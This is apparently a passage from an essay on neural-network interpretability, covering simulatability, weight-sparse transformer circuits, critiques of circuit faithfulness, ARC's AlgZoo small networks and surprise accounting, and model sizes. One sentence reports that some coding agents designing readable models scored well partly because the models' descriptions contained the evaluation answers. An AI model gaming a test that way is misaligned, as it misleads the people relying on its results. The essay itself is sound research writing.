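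Lage and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a model that predicted complications from pneumonia had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Researchers who inspected the model realised that patients with asthma had done better only because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might have sent those patients home. Strictly, this example shows the value of being able to read a model's parts, since the researchers could find the fault without simulating any patient's prediction.

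The best argument for simulatability is that researchers can measure it, by checking whether a person works out the model's output correctly and timing how long it takes. People's own sense of how well they understand a model is less reliable. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations generally improved people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on their understanding when researchers tested it.

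A measurable task also provides a numerical target for setting a size budget. Slack and colleagues treat simulating a model and answering small what-if questions about it as a minimum, so a model that people can't do this with shouldn't count as interpretable, and one that they can may still fall short. For example, a defence lawyer whose client has received a high risk score from a model may want to check that the score is correct and argue about how it would change if one fact were different. The lawyer needs to simulate the model to do either, but doesn't need to know why its designers chose those weights.

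### Calculators, solvers and AI readers

If readers may use a computer freely, they can simulate any network of practical size, so simulatability as a target excludes none of these networks. For readers with tools, it is more useful to ask which facts about the model they can establish, as with the explanation queries, and which they must take on trust.

A calculator requires little trust because a person can repeat any step by hand, but a solver requires more. If the solver reports that changing two inputs would reverse a decision, the reader can confirm this by running the model with those changes. If it reports that no single change would reverse the decision, the reader must trust the solver, test every input, or use a separate program to check a proof.

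An AI reader could handle far more steps than a person, but current evidence doesn't support trusting its answers without checks. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o printed descriptions of small prediction models and asked it questions about their behaviour. On 157 questions set aside for testing, it answered 69% correctly for an ordinary linear regression, 66% for a tree with eight leaves, and 17% for TabPFN, a neural network that predicts much more accurately. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well score higher.

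Singh and colleagues then had coding agents design new models that would predict well and score highly on such questions. One predicted almost as well as TabPFN and scored 71%. But some others scored well partly because their printed descriptions contained the answers to the questions used during development.

Some descriptions were simpler than the models they described. One design prints a single slope for each input but makes its predictions with a more complicated function. A person or AI reading the printout simulates only the printout and has to trust that it matches the model. A size or depth limit meant to keep a model readable would have to apply to the model that runs.

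An AI reader may also answer without using the description, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises about language models as simulators. The reader might, for instance, guess from general knowledge that a higher income makes a loan more likely. Its score would then be weak evidence of how readable the model is. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their own scores reflect readability for people.

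The right size limit for an AI reader is also unknown. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested AI agents on 80 models, each following a hidden decision-tree rule one to four levels deep. Depth alone didn't explain how hard a rule was to recover. Agents did better on rules that a single input could closely approximate, even among rules of the same depth.

A person can check an AI reader by simulating a random sample of cases, provided that each case is small enough for a person to work through. If 59 checks in a row find no mistake, the person can be 95% confident that the AI is wrong on fewer than 5% of cases of that kind. At 50 steps per case and five seconds per step, this takes about four hours. Ruling out an error rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million checks, so to rule out rare failures the person needs a proof or has to trust the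 AI.

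## Language models trained with few connections

Weight-sparse transformers are the closest existing test of combining a component constraint with a size limit. Each unit has few connections, and the designer limits the total number of nonzero weights in advance. The models can still predict computer code or simple stories.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues train their models in the usual way, but after every training step they keep only the entries with the largest magnitude in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can come back if a later step makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily during the first half of training to the target, about one weight in 1,000 for the sparsest models. They also limit the activations, the values that units output, but less strictly, keeping about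 a quarter of them.

Most of the models have eight layers, each 2,048 channels wide. They were trained on Python code that OpenAI's language models wrote. Much of that code is deliberately simple and repetitive, which probably makes readable circuits easier to find.

The rule fixes the fraction of nonzero weights in a whole matrix, so it limits the average number of connections per neuron, but any one neuron can still have many. The models also contain one dense part, a table that adjusts the prediction of the next token based on the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table holds about 4.2 million numbers. It is easy to use despite its length because a reader needs only one row at a time, but the whole table would still count toward a limit on description length.

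### How to measure a task circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, the right choice between `.add` and `+=` depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. In another, the model has to distinguish a `for` loop from a `while` loop.

For each task, the pruning method searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and a loss of 0.15 means the model gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%. A node in the circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the list of numbers that passes through the network. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

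The main measure of circuit size is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the tasks, which gives little weight to unusually large circuits. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

At any given task loss, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted Python equally well overall. When Gao and colleagues removed each circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on its task collapsed. At least by these tests, the circuits are both necessary and sufficient for their tasks.

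### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit they traced picks the quotation mark that closes a Python string. In the text `print('hello`, the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, `('`.

Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to this token. One is positive for both `('` and `("`, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records whether the quotation mark is single or double.

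An attention head in layer 10 then copies this record to the end of the text. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position by multiplying a number from the current position, the query, by a number from that earlier position, the key. It then copies another number, the value, from the positions with high scores. In this head, the query is always positive, the first neuron supplies the key, and the second supplies the value.

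Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the keys for `print`, `('` and `hello` are 0, 5 and 0, and the query is 1. Softmax gives `('` about 98.7% of the attention. If its value is −1 and the other values are 0, the head outputs about −0.99, which favours a single quotation mark. If the token were `("` instead, its value would be +1 and the output would favour a double quotation mark.

This circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, which makes it about as large as the models that people managed to simulate without tools. Gao and colleagues also checked its nodes on the rest of the training data and found that only some keep a single meaning there.

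### Counting brackets, and a failure the circuit predicted

In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit marks every opening bracket. An attention head in layer 2 averages these marks over all the tokens so far to measure nesting depth. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold, and if the average is higher, the model predicts `]]`.

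An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens scores 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten scores 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens without new brackets, its score falls to 0.1 and the model should misclassify it as flat.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the unpruned model, which did fail on long nested lists. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. The circuit also suggested how to cause the opposite error. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list raises the average, and this made the model predict `]]`. These tests are better evidence of understanding than a low task loss, because the circuit let the researchers predict how the whole model would behave on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

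The simplified bracket circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, but Gao and colleagues did a lot of editing to reach it. They switched off a later attention layer that repeated part of the computation, and rescaled other nodes to compensate. The six channels they kept have 283 edges to the rest of the network. They also left 11 attention channels and 48 neurons out of the description, which account for another 1,217 edges.

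The third circuit tracks the type of a variable. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code created the variable, and later uses the name to look up what is there. Its seven channels have 100 edges in total.

Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace the quotation-mark circuit, which has 41 edges, from the wiring alone, but they think this would be difficult for the other two circuits. Each circuit took about a researcher-day to find, with examples of the task to work from, so a short diagram is a poor guide to how long the search took.

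### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Three sparse models had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, and a dense one had 1.4 million. On two language tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

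Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsensical task. After the opening of a sentence about a boy, such as "when leo went to the woods", the next word had to be "is", and after one about a girl it had to be "when". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for correctly predicting "he" or "she" had about ten nodes. A commenter on the post suggests that pruning can produce almost any result in a large network by removing some of the parts that normally cancel each other out.

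Another experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned one model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A model can predict the pronoun in these sentences either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using mainly the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits used the second rule. These circuits were small and accurate on the examples used for pruning, but they didn't work the way the original model did.

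Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results are little evidence of whether sparse training itself is promising. Part of the problem may also come from Drori's choice to set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, instead of holding them at their average value as Gao and colleagues do. Drori thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

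Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In part of this test, researchers replace the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, instead of with its average value. If the node is irrelevant, the circuit should still work.

How researchers compare circuits can also affect their conclusions. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in formal proofs. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in a dense model overlapped heavily with those in a model with 75% of its weights at zero. But many heads had tied scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Researchers who claim that a task needs only a small circuit therefore need to specify how they extracted the circuit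 and what they required of it besides a low loss.

### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can study individual weights without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test whether they can briefly describe when a given weight matters across text like the model's training data.

Researchers set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then reads the passages that account for 90% of the change and writes up to 100 short Python functions. Each function is meant to pick out the positions where the weight matters, for example those where the current token is `import` or `from`.

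A description scores well if the weight matters where the description applies and doesn't matter elsewhere. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.00100. If the researchers restore the weight only where the description applies, the increase shrinks to 0.00010, so this recovers 90% of the effect. If they restore it only where the description doesn't apply, the increase is 0.00095, so this recovers only 5%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 95% (100% − 5%), so it is 90%.

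A description passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all positions. The second condition rules out descriptions such as "every token", which would recover the whole effect without explaining it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then score the best description on text the language model hasn't seen. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, uses ten separate samples of this text. It counts a weight only if its average score passes the threshold and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get.

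| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures are percentages of the nonzero weights in a sample from each model's feed-forward layers. Drori's two models have the same architecture, so the gap between 9.6% and 1.5% is the clearest evidence that sparsity helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss pass the strictest test.

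Some weights have specific roles. One neuron that responds to numbers in the model of Gao and colleagues has nine nonzero input weights. The method gave these weights separate descriptions, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

The rates probably understate how many weights have a simple role. The Python functions use nearby tokens, so they can't easily express that the current token is inside an open string or that a phrase refers to a person. The rates also depend on which language model is used as the reader. Changing it moved them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

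A passing description is only a partial explanation, because it describes when a weight matters but not what the weight contributes to the computation. At a robust rate of 15%, a model with 50,000 nonzero weights would have 42,500 without even a reliable description of when they matter.

### Why wider models do better

Sparser weights make a model less capable, but Gao and colleagues could increase capability and shrink circuits by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

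A wider network can do everything a narrower one can, because it can leave the extra neurons unconnected. It can also spread the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections and less need to combine unrelated concepts.

A wider model's wiring takes longer to describe, even with the same number of nonzero weights. Suppose a model has one million nonzero weights among 100 million possible positions. Specifying their positions takes about 8.1 million bits, not counting the bits for their values. With a billion possible positions, it takes about 11.4 million bits, about 40% more, or 3.3 extra bits per weight. Both models count as the same size under a limit on nonzero weights. The longer description may still be better for a reader, since a description with cleaner parts can be easier to follow than a shorter one that packs several concepts into each neuron.

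Longer training didn't improve the trade-off in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that more training text made the models better at predicting code but generally made their task circuits larger.

### The cost of sparsity

A sparse model requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of similar capability, but Gao and colleagues found that its task circuits are about 16 times smaller.

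Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. The fastest circuitry on a graphics chip multiplies solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights in irregular positions don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, this circuitry can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. A program can multiply all the zeros on the fast circuitry, or skip them on circuitry that is about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues found that skipping them is faster only when less than 1% of the weights are nonzero.

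Training also takes extra computation and memory. To decide which weights to keep, the program computes an update for every position in the matrix, including those at zero, and stores the running averages that the training method needs for each one. Better software could reduce this overhead, but Gao and colleagues argue that even chips built for irregular sparsity couldn't match the efficiency of chips built for dense matrices, because the extra wiring takes up space.

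Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is also difficult. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but say that more complex behaviour would produce extremely large circuits even if the method worked well.

### Attempts to avoid the cost

One way to save computing is to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In the sparse model, they found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark, and changed its value from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both results are preliminary,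 and studying a large model this way still requires training a sparse partner for it. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the partner to a narrow but important subject, such as deception.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start instead with an already trained dense model. They replace each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, which creates intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs.

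They did this for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2, a dense language model from 2019. After they trained the nonzero values further, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start. Both had about 26.8 million nonzero weights in these layers. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, over 99% less than the 2.88 billion used for the sparse training. This doesn't count the text used to train GPT-2 itself, but a trained model is often already available.

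On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two models were broadly similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the converted model harmed its performance, while removing the circuit from the sparsely trained model had almost no effect on performance or improved it.

The main weakness of this comparison is that neither model is very sparse. About one weight in three is nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues show that their method can produce moderately sparse models with little compute, but they don't show that it can produce models as sparse as those with the most readable circuits.

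*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each of the model's five feed-forward layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active in each layer can affect the result for any token, so at most 40 are active per token. The model matches the loss of a dense model that has an eighth as many neurons per layer.

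For 14 of 15 story prompts, Korznikov and colleagues found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that gave the next word at least 95% of its original probability. The median was 12 neurons. Each circuit explains a single prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work on every example of a task. Limiting the number of neurons gives a reader fewer of them to consider for one prediction, but each still has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, so a circuit of 12 neurons involves 6,144 weights.

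Sparse training may also be unnecessary for some purposes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary dense models are as sparse a set of units as the features researchers extract with a separate network. If so, researchers may be able to find fairly small circuits in the models they already have. But a dense model still has a weight between almost every pair of connected units, and many of these connections may do nothing useful. One of the researchers behind the OpenAI models writes in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that the big advantage of forcing weights to zero is that it reliably eliminates such connections.

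### From one task to the whole model

If every task had a circuit with at most 50 edges, a reader could understand any one circuit fairly quickly. But that wouldn't limit the work of understanding the whole model, which might perform millions of tasks. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks that even a small model trained on Python code performs.

Circuits for different tasks can also affect each other. Pruning holds fixed some values that change with the text in normal use. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 32 edges that the task doesn't use. To rule out that unusual code could change the result through these edges, a reader would have to examine what they connect to.

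Tracing a component's inputs back through the network quickly becomes a lot of work. If each component has ten inputs, going back three steps can lead to as many as 1,000 others. Some of these paths may meet, which would lower the number, but limiting each component's connections doesn't guarantee that they will.

The limit on nonzero weights also limits the work of computing the whole model by hand. With ten million nonzero weights, a reader would need at most ten million multiplications per token, plus the work of attention and other fixed operations. At five seconds each, the multiplications alone would take about 19 months. The quotation-mark circuit has nine edges, so the same reader could do its multiplications in 45 seconds.

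## Tiny networks that remain unexplained

Researchers who studied weight-sparse language models explained a few narrow tasks and left most of each model unexamined. Starting with very small networks helps show how large a network anyone can explain completely. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks with no restriction on what each part could do. The largest one that the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed.

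### Finding the second-largest number

The collection has four families of networks, one for each task. The centre has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 7, the answer is position 3.

These networks are recurrent, so they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. At each step, every hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the new number and the previous values of all the hidden neurons, then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative (the ReLU rule). After the last number, the network computes a score for each position and picks the position with the highest score. The figures below are for lists of independent random numbers drawn from the standard bell curve.

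| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Multiplications per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | over 99.99% | 16 |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 72 |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 2,880 |

A person taking five seconds per multiplication could work out one answer from the 432-parameter network by hand in four hours, but explaining why its weights give the right answer 95.3% of the time is much harder.

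### Two standards for an explanation

The Alignment Research Center treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, a figure for the network's performance deduced from its structure. Unlike sampling, such an estimate can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The centre's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, a crude analysis suggests that its output averages 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate is 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because nothing yet connects those 100 inputs to the other million.

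One standard requires a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy to be as close as an estimate from sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Estimating 10% because there are ten positions to choose from is mechanistic, but it is off by 85 percentage points.

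The other standard is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) works through a Boolean circuit with eight inputs that always outputs 1. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible input combinations could have given a 0 or a 1, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

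Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR of two random bits outputs 1 three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 results now adds only log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, and the total falls to about 107. A complete explanation is that the two halves of the circuit feeding the OR are exact opposites, so one of them always outputs 1. Checking this takes 15 more bits for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates. This fully explains the 256 results and brings the total down to 23 bits.

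For a trained network, the centre compares this total surprise with the bits of optimisation used to produce the network. Roughly speaking, picking the best of 2^40 random candidates is 40 bits of optimisation. If the total surprise is no higher than the optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and the centre calls this full understanding.

### Ten parameters, six regions

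The smallest of the three networks reads two numbers, x and then y, and has to pick the smaller one. Its weights follow a simple pattern, which these made-up values reproduce:

```
after x:   a = max(0, x)                    b = max(0, -x)
after y:   A = max(0, y - 0.8a + 1.2b)      B = max(0, -y + 1.2a - 0.8b)
result:    D = B - A
```

D is the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1, so it should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. Which neurons are active depends on the inputs, and within each region where the same neurons are active, D is a linear function of x and y. If x is positive, there are three regions:

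| Region | Active neurons after y | D |
|---|---|---|
| y below 0.8x | B | 1.2x − y |
| y between 0.8x and 1.2x | A and B | 2x − 2y |
| y above 1.2x | A | 0.8x − y |

D has the right sign throughout. A negative x gives three similar regions, for a total of six.

In the outer regions, the weights can change a little without causing mistakes. The middle regions contain the line where x equals y, so the coefficients of x and y must match almost exactly there. If the weight of 1.2 from a to B were 1.201, D would be 2.001x − 2y in the middle region of the table. With x = 1 and y = 1.0003, D would be slightly positive, and the network would wrongly pick y as the smaller number.

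In the trained network, the coefficients in the middle regions match to about one part in 2,048 (2^11). The network therefore makes mistakes only in two thin slivers beside the line x = y. All directions from the origin are equally likely, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle. That share is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

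Alignment Research Center counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions
- 22 bits for the close match in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits. The second item may be double-counted, because the table shows that the coefficients of x in the outer regions are the weights between hidden neurons, here 1.2 and 0.8. Without it, the total is 36 bits. Training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal, so either figure could plausibly match the optimisation behind the network, but nobody has measured that optimisation directly.

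The analysis also shows that setting every weight between hidden neurons to exactly 1 or −1 makes D proportional to x − y everywhere and raises the accuracy to 100%.

### Why checking regions stops working

The sign of the first number divides the inputs into two regions, and the second number divides these into six. Further steps keep dividing them, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each of the remaining eight steps in the 432-parameter network tripled the number of regions, there would be 39,366, and the network's 16 neurons could produce many more.

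Surprise accounting rules out an explanation this long. At 32 bits each, the 432 weights take 13,824 bits, which is an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. Checking 39,366 regions would take almost three times as many, even at one bit each. The computation needed grows in the same way, so checking regions is also less efficient than sampling.

The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter network. The made-up network above has an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of x and y swaps the two neurons and reverses the sign of D, so checking the three regions for positive x also covers the other three. The trained network's symmetries are only approximate, so relying on them saves computation but can make the estimate less accurate.

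The researchers produced two estimates for this network, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they more or less fully understand the network, but they are less sure than about the smaller one. They also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

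### What 16 neurons do, and what remains unknown

The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this approach, so the researchers looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 have almost no input from the other neurons. Together they keep track of the largest number so far. For a list that starts 3, 5, 4, their values are approximately:

| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
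|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number so far is negative.

Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number is below the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the second-latest number, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. Leaving out a number is useful because the maximum changes only if that number was the largest, and it then falls to the second-largest. The researchers extended this idea to all ten positions and built a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time.

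However, they couldn't show that the trained network works like the one they built. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in their design. Their descriptions of the first five also treat small weights as zero, and the resulting errors matter more for more complex neurons. They therefore have a partial account of the network and no adequate estimate of how accurate that account is.

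### An open challenge

The Alignment Research Center challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the test averages the squared error over many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its weights. The center says matching sampling on most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough, and that full understanding would be harder still.

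Nobody appears to have met the challenge. In the comments under *AlgZoo*, one reader described the values of four neurons with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fitted closely, but the reader called it "far from a complete explanation" and had not yet studied most of the other neurons.

Another reader, Keane, found that the network was always right when every number except the two largest was set to zero, and that disabling almost any neuron severely reduced its accuracy. Keane later showed that if the pattern of active neurons is known in advance, all the steps after the second of the two large numbers combine into one linear operation. Someone replied asking for an estimate of the accuracy based on patterns deduced from the weights, not just observed. Keane was getting close but wasn't sure the latest analysis did this,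 and the thread contains no such estimate.

As of late September 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had listed no follow-up on its blog. It had announced a public contest, but for estimating the output of networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, says that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" that involves finding learned structure and using it in an estimate. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, gives odds of less than 50-50 that explaining an interesting behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training.

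### Random networks can be easier

The centre has had more success with much larger, untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied loop-free networks with random weights. One type has four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or 327,680 weights. Their method uses the average activations in one layer, and how those activations vary together, to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. It estimated the network's average output more accurately than sampling did across a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

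The method works because the layers are wide and the weights are random, so small effects tend to average out. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, up to a constant factor, the squared error is at most (L/n)^K for L hidden layers of n neurons, where K depends on how much detail the method tracks. For K = 3, this expression is about 1 in 260,000 for their network. With ten steps and 16 neurons, it would be about 1 in 4. The conjecture doesn't cover recurrent or trained networks. The Alignment Research Center expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, because reusing weights can create structure that is very unlikely in a random loop-free network.

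### Proofs that a network is accurate

A mathematical proof is a stricter kind of explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which the Alignment Research Center supported, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer on an algorithmic task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. According to the center, checking every input gives the best bound but makes the proof very long. For a network that picks the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, the proof would have to check about 16.8 million inputs. The shortest proof takes one line and shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

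Between these extremes, Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs that use what they had learned about how the network works. The more structure a proof used, the better its bound for a given length. This supports the idea that a short proof with a strong bound reflects understanding. It also lets researchers measure understanding by counting the steps in a proof and comparing the accuracy it guarantees with the network's true accuracy.

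The drawback is that a proof has to account for every possible interaction in the network, including those that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose 100 minor connections can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. Without more information about them, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, in case all the shifts are in the same direction. If their directions are unrelated, the total is typically only about 0.1. In the transformer experiment, the bounds became weaker as the proofs got shorter.

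For this reason, the centre considers proofs unworkable for large networks. It prefers to assume that such effects are unrelated until someone points out a pattern. An estimate made this way for the same transformer was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But it isn't a guarantee, because someone could later find a pattern that changes it.

### Is the standard too strict?

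Researchers have explained other small networks by looser standards. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a system that automatically converts small trained recurrent networks into Python programs, and it solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (Casper, 2023) describes a contest to recover the rule that generated the training labels for a one-layer transformer. The winners explained how the network worked instead of finding the rule, and Casper accepted their explanation with some reservations.

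Surprise accounting sets a much higher standard for explanations than most people would. For a reader who only wants to know what the 432-parameter network is for, it's enough to say that it finds the second-largest number in a list, which a short Python program can also do. But the network gives a wrong answer for about one list in 21, and a reader who needs to know when it fails needs a fuller explanation, because neither that description nor the program shows which lists it gets wrong or why.

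Strict explanations matter most for rare failures. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent events coincide, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding its probability by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the events were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

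In another respect, the standard is looser than ordinary understanding, because no person has to understand the explanation, which, the centre writes, "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate an average. An explanation could therefore meet the challenge without making the 432-parameter network readable to people. People could also learn to predict most of the network's answers and still not have an explanation that meets the challenge.

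Another fair objection is that nobody trained these networks to be readable. They show how hard it can be to explain ordinary trained networks, but not networks trained to be sparse.

### What a limit of 432 parameters achieves

A limit of 432 parameters, on its own, would allow a network that specialists have failed to explain by their own standard. A limit of this size therefore doesn't make full explanation easy, though it may still be possible. A limit of 32 parameters wouldn't guarantee a full explanation either, because the centre analysed only one network of that size in detail. The three networks also differ in depth and number of neurons, so comparing them can't show how much of the difficulty comes from size alone.

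A size limit can exclude the more readable of two networks. The centre's hand-built network for ten numbers has 22 hidden neurons and 726 parameters, counting those set to zero. A limit of 500 parameters would allow the trained network but exclude the hand-built one, which its designers understand and which makes fewer mistakes. Counting only nonzero weights might reverse this.

The researchers made the most progress on neurons with few strong connections, which suggests that limiting each neuron's connections would help. But such neurons are also the easiest to recognise, so the researchers might have started with them anyway. A better test would be to train networks on the same task with this limit, then try to estimate their accuracy from the weights.

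## Whether realistic networks could keep to such limits

The largest network that the Alignment Research Center's researchers think they more or less understand has 32 parameters. Perhaps a fifth of people can get through 50 arithmetic steps with a worksheet. The language models that companies release have billions of parameters. Better training might close a twofold or tenfold gap, but this one is far larger.

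### The size of current models

The French company Mistral AI released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports the company's figures of one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The model is a mixture of experts, so it contains many specialised subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each step uses four of 128 experts plus one shared expert. The model card, cited in the same article, gives about 52 billion active parameters.

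For each token, the model multiplies every active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. With 49 billion active weights, that takes about 98 billion operations. A person doing one operation per second without a break would need about 3,100 years to compute a single token.

The result is much the same for smaller models. The table adds three, with sizes from Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* and *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025).

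| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Operations per token | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Ministral | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion | 190 years |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 12 billion | 380 years |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 82 billion | 2,600 years |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion | 3,100 years |

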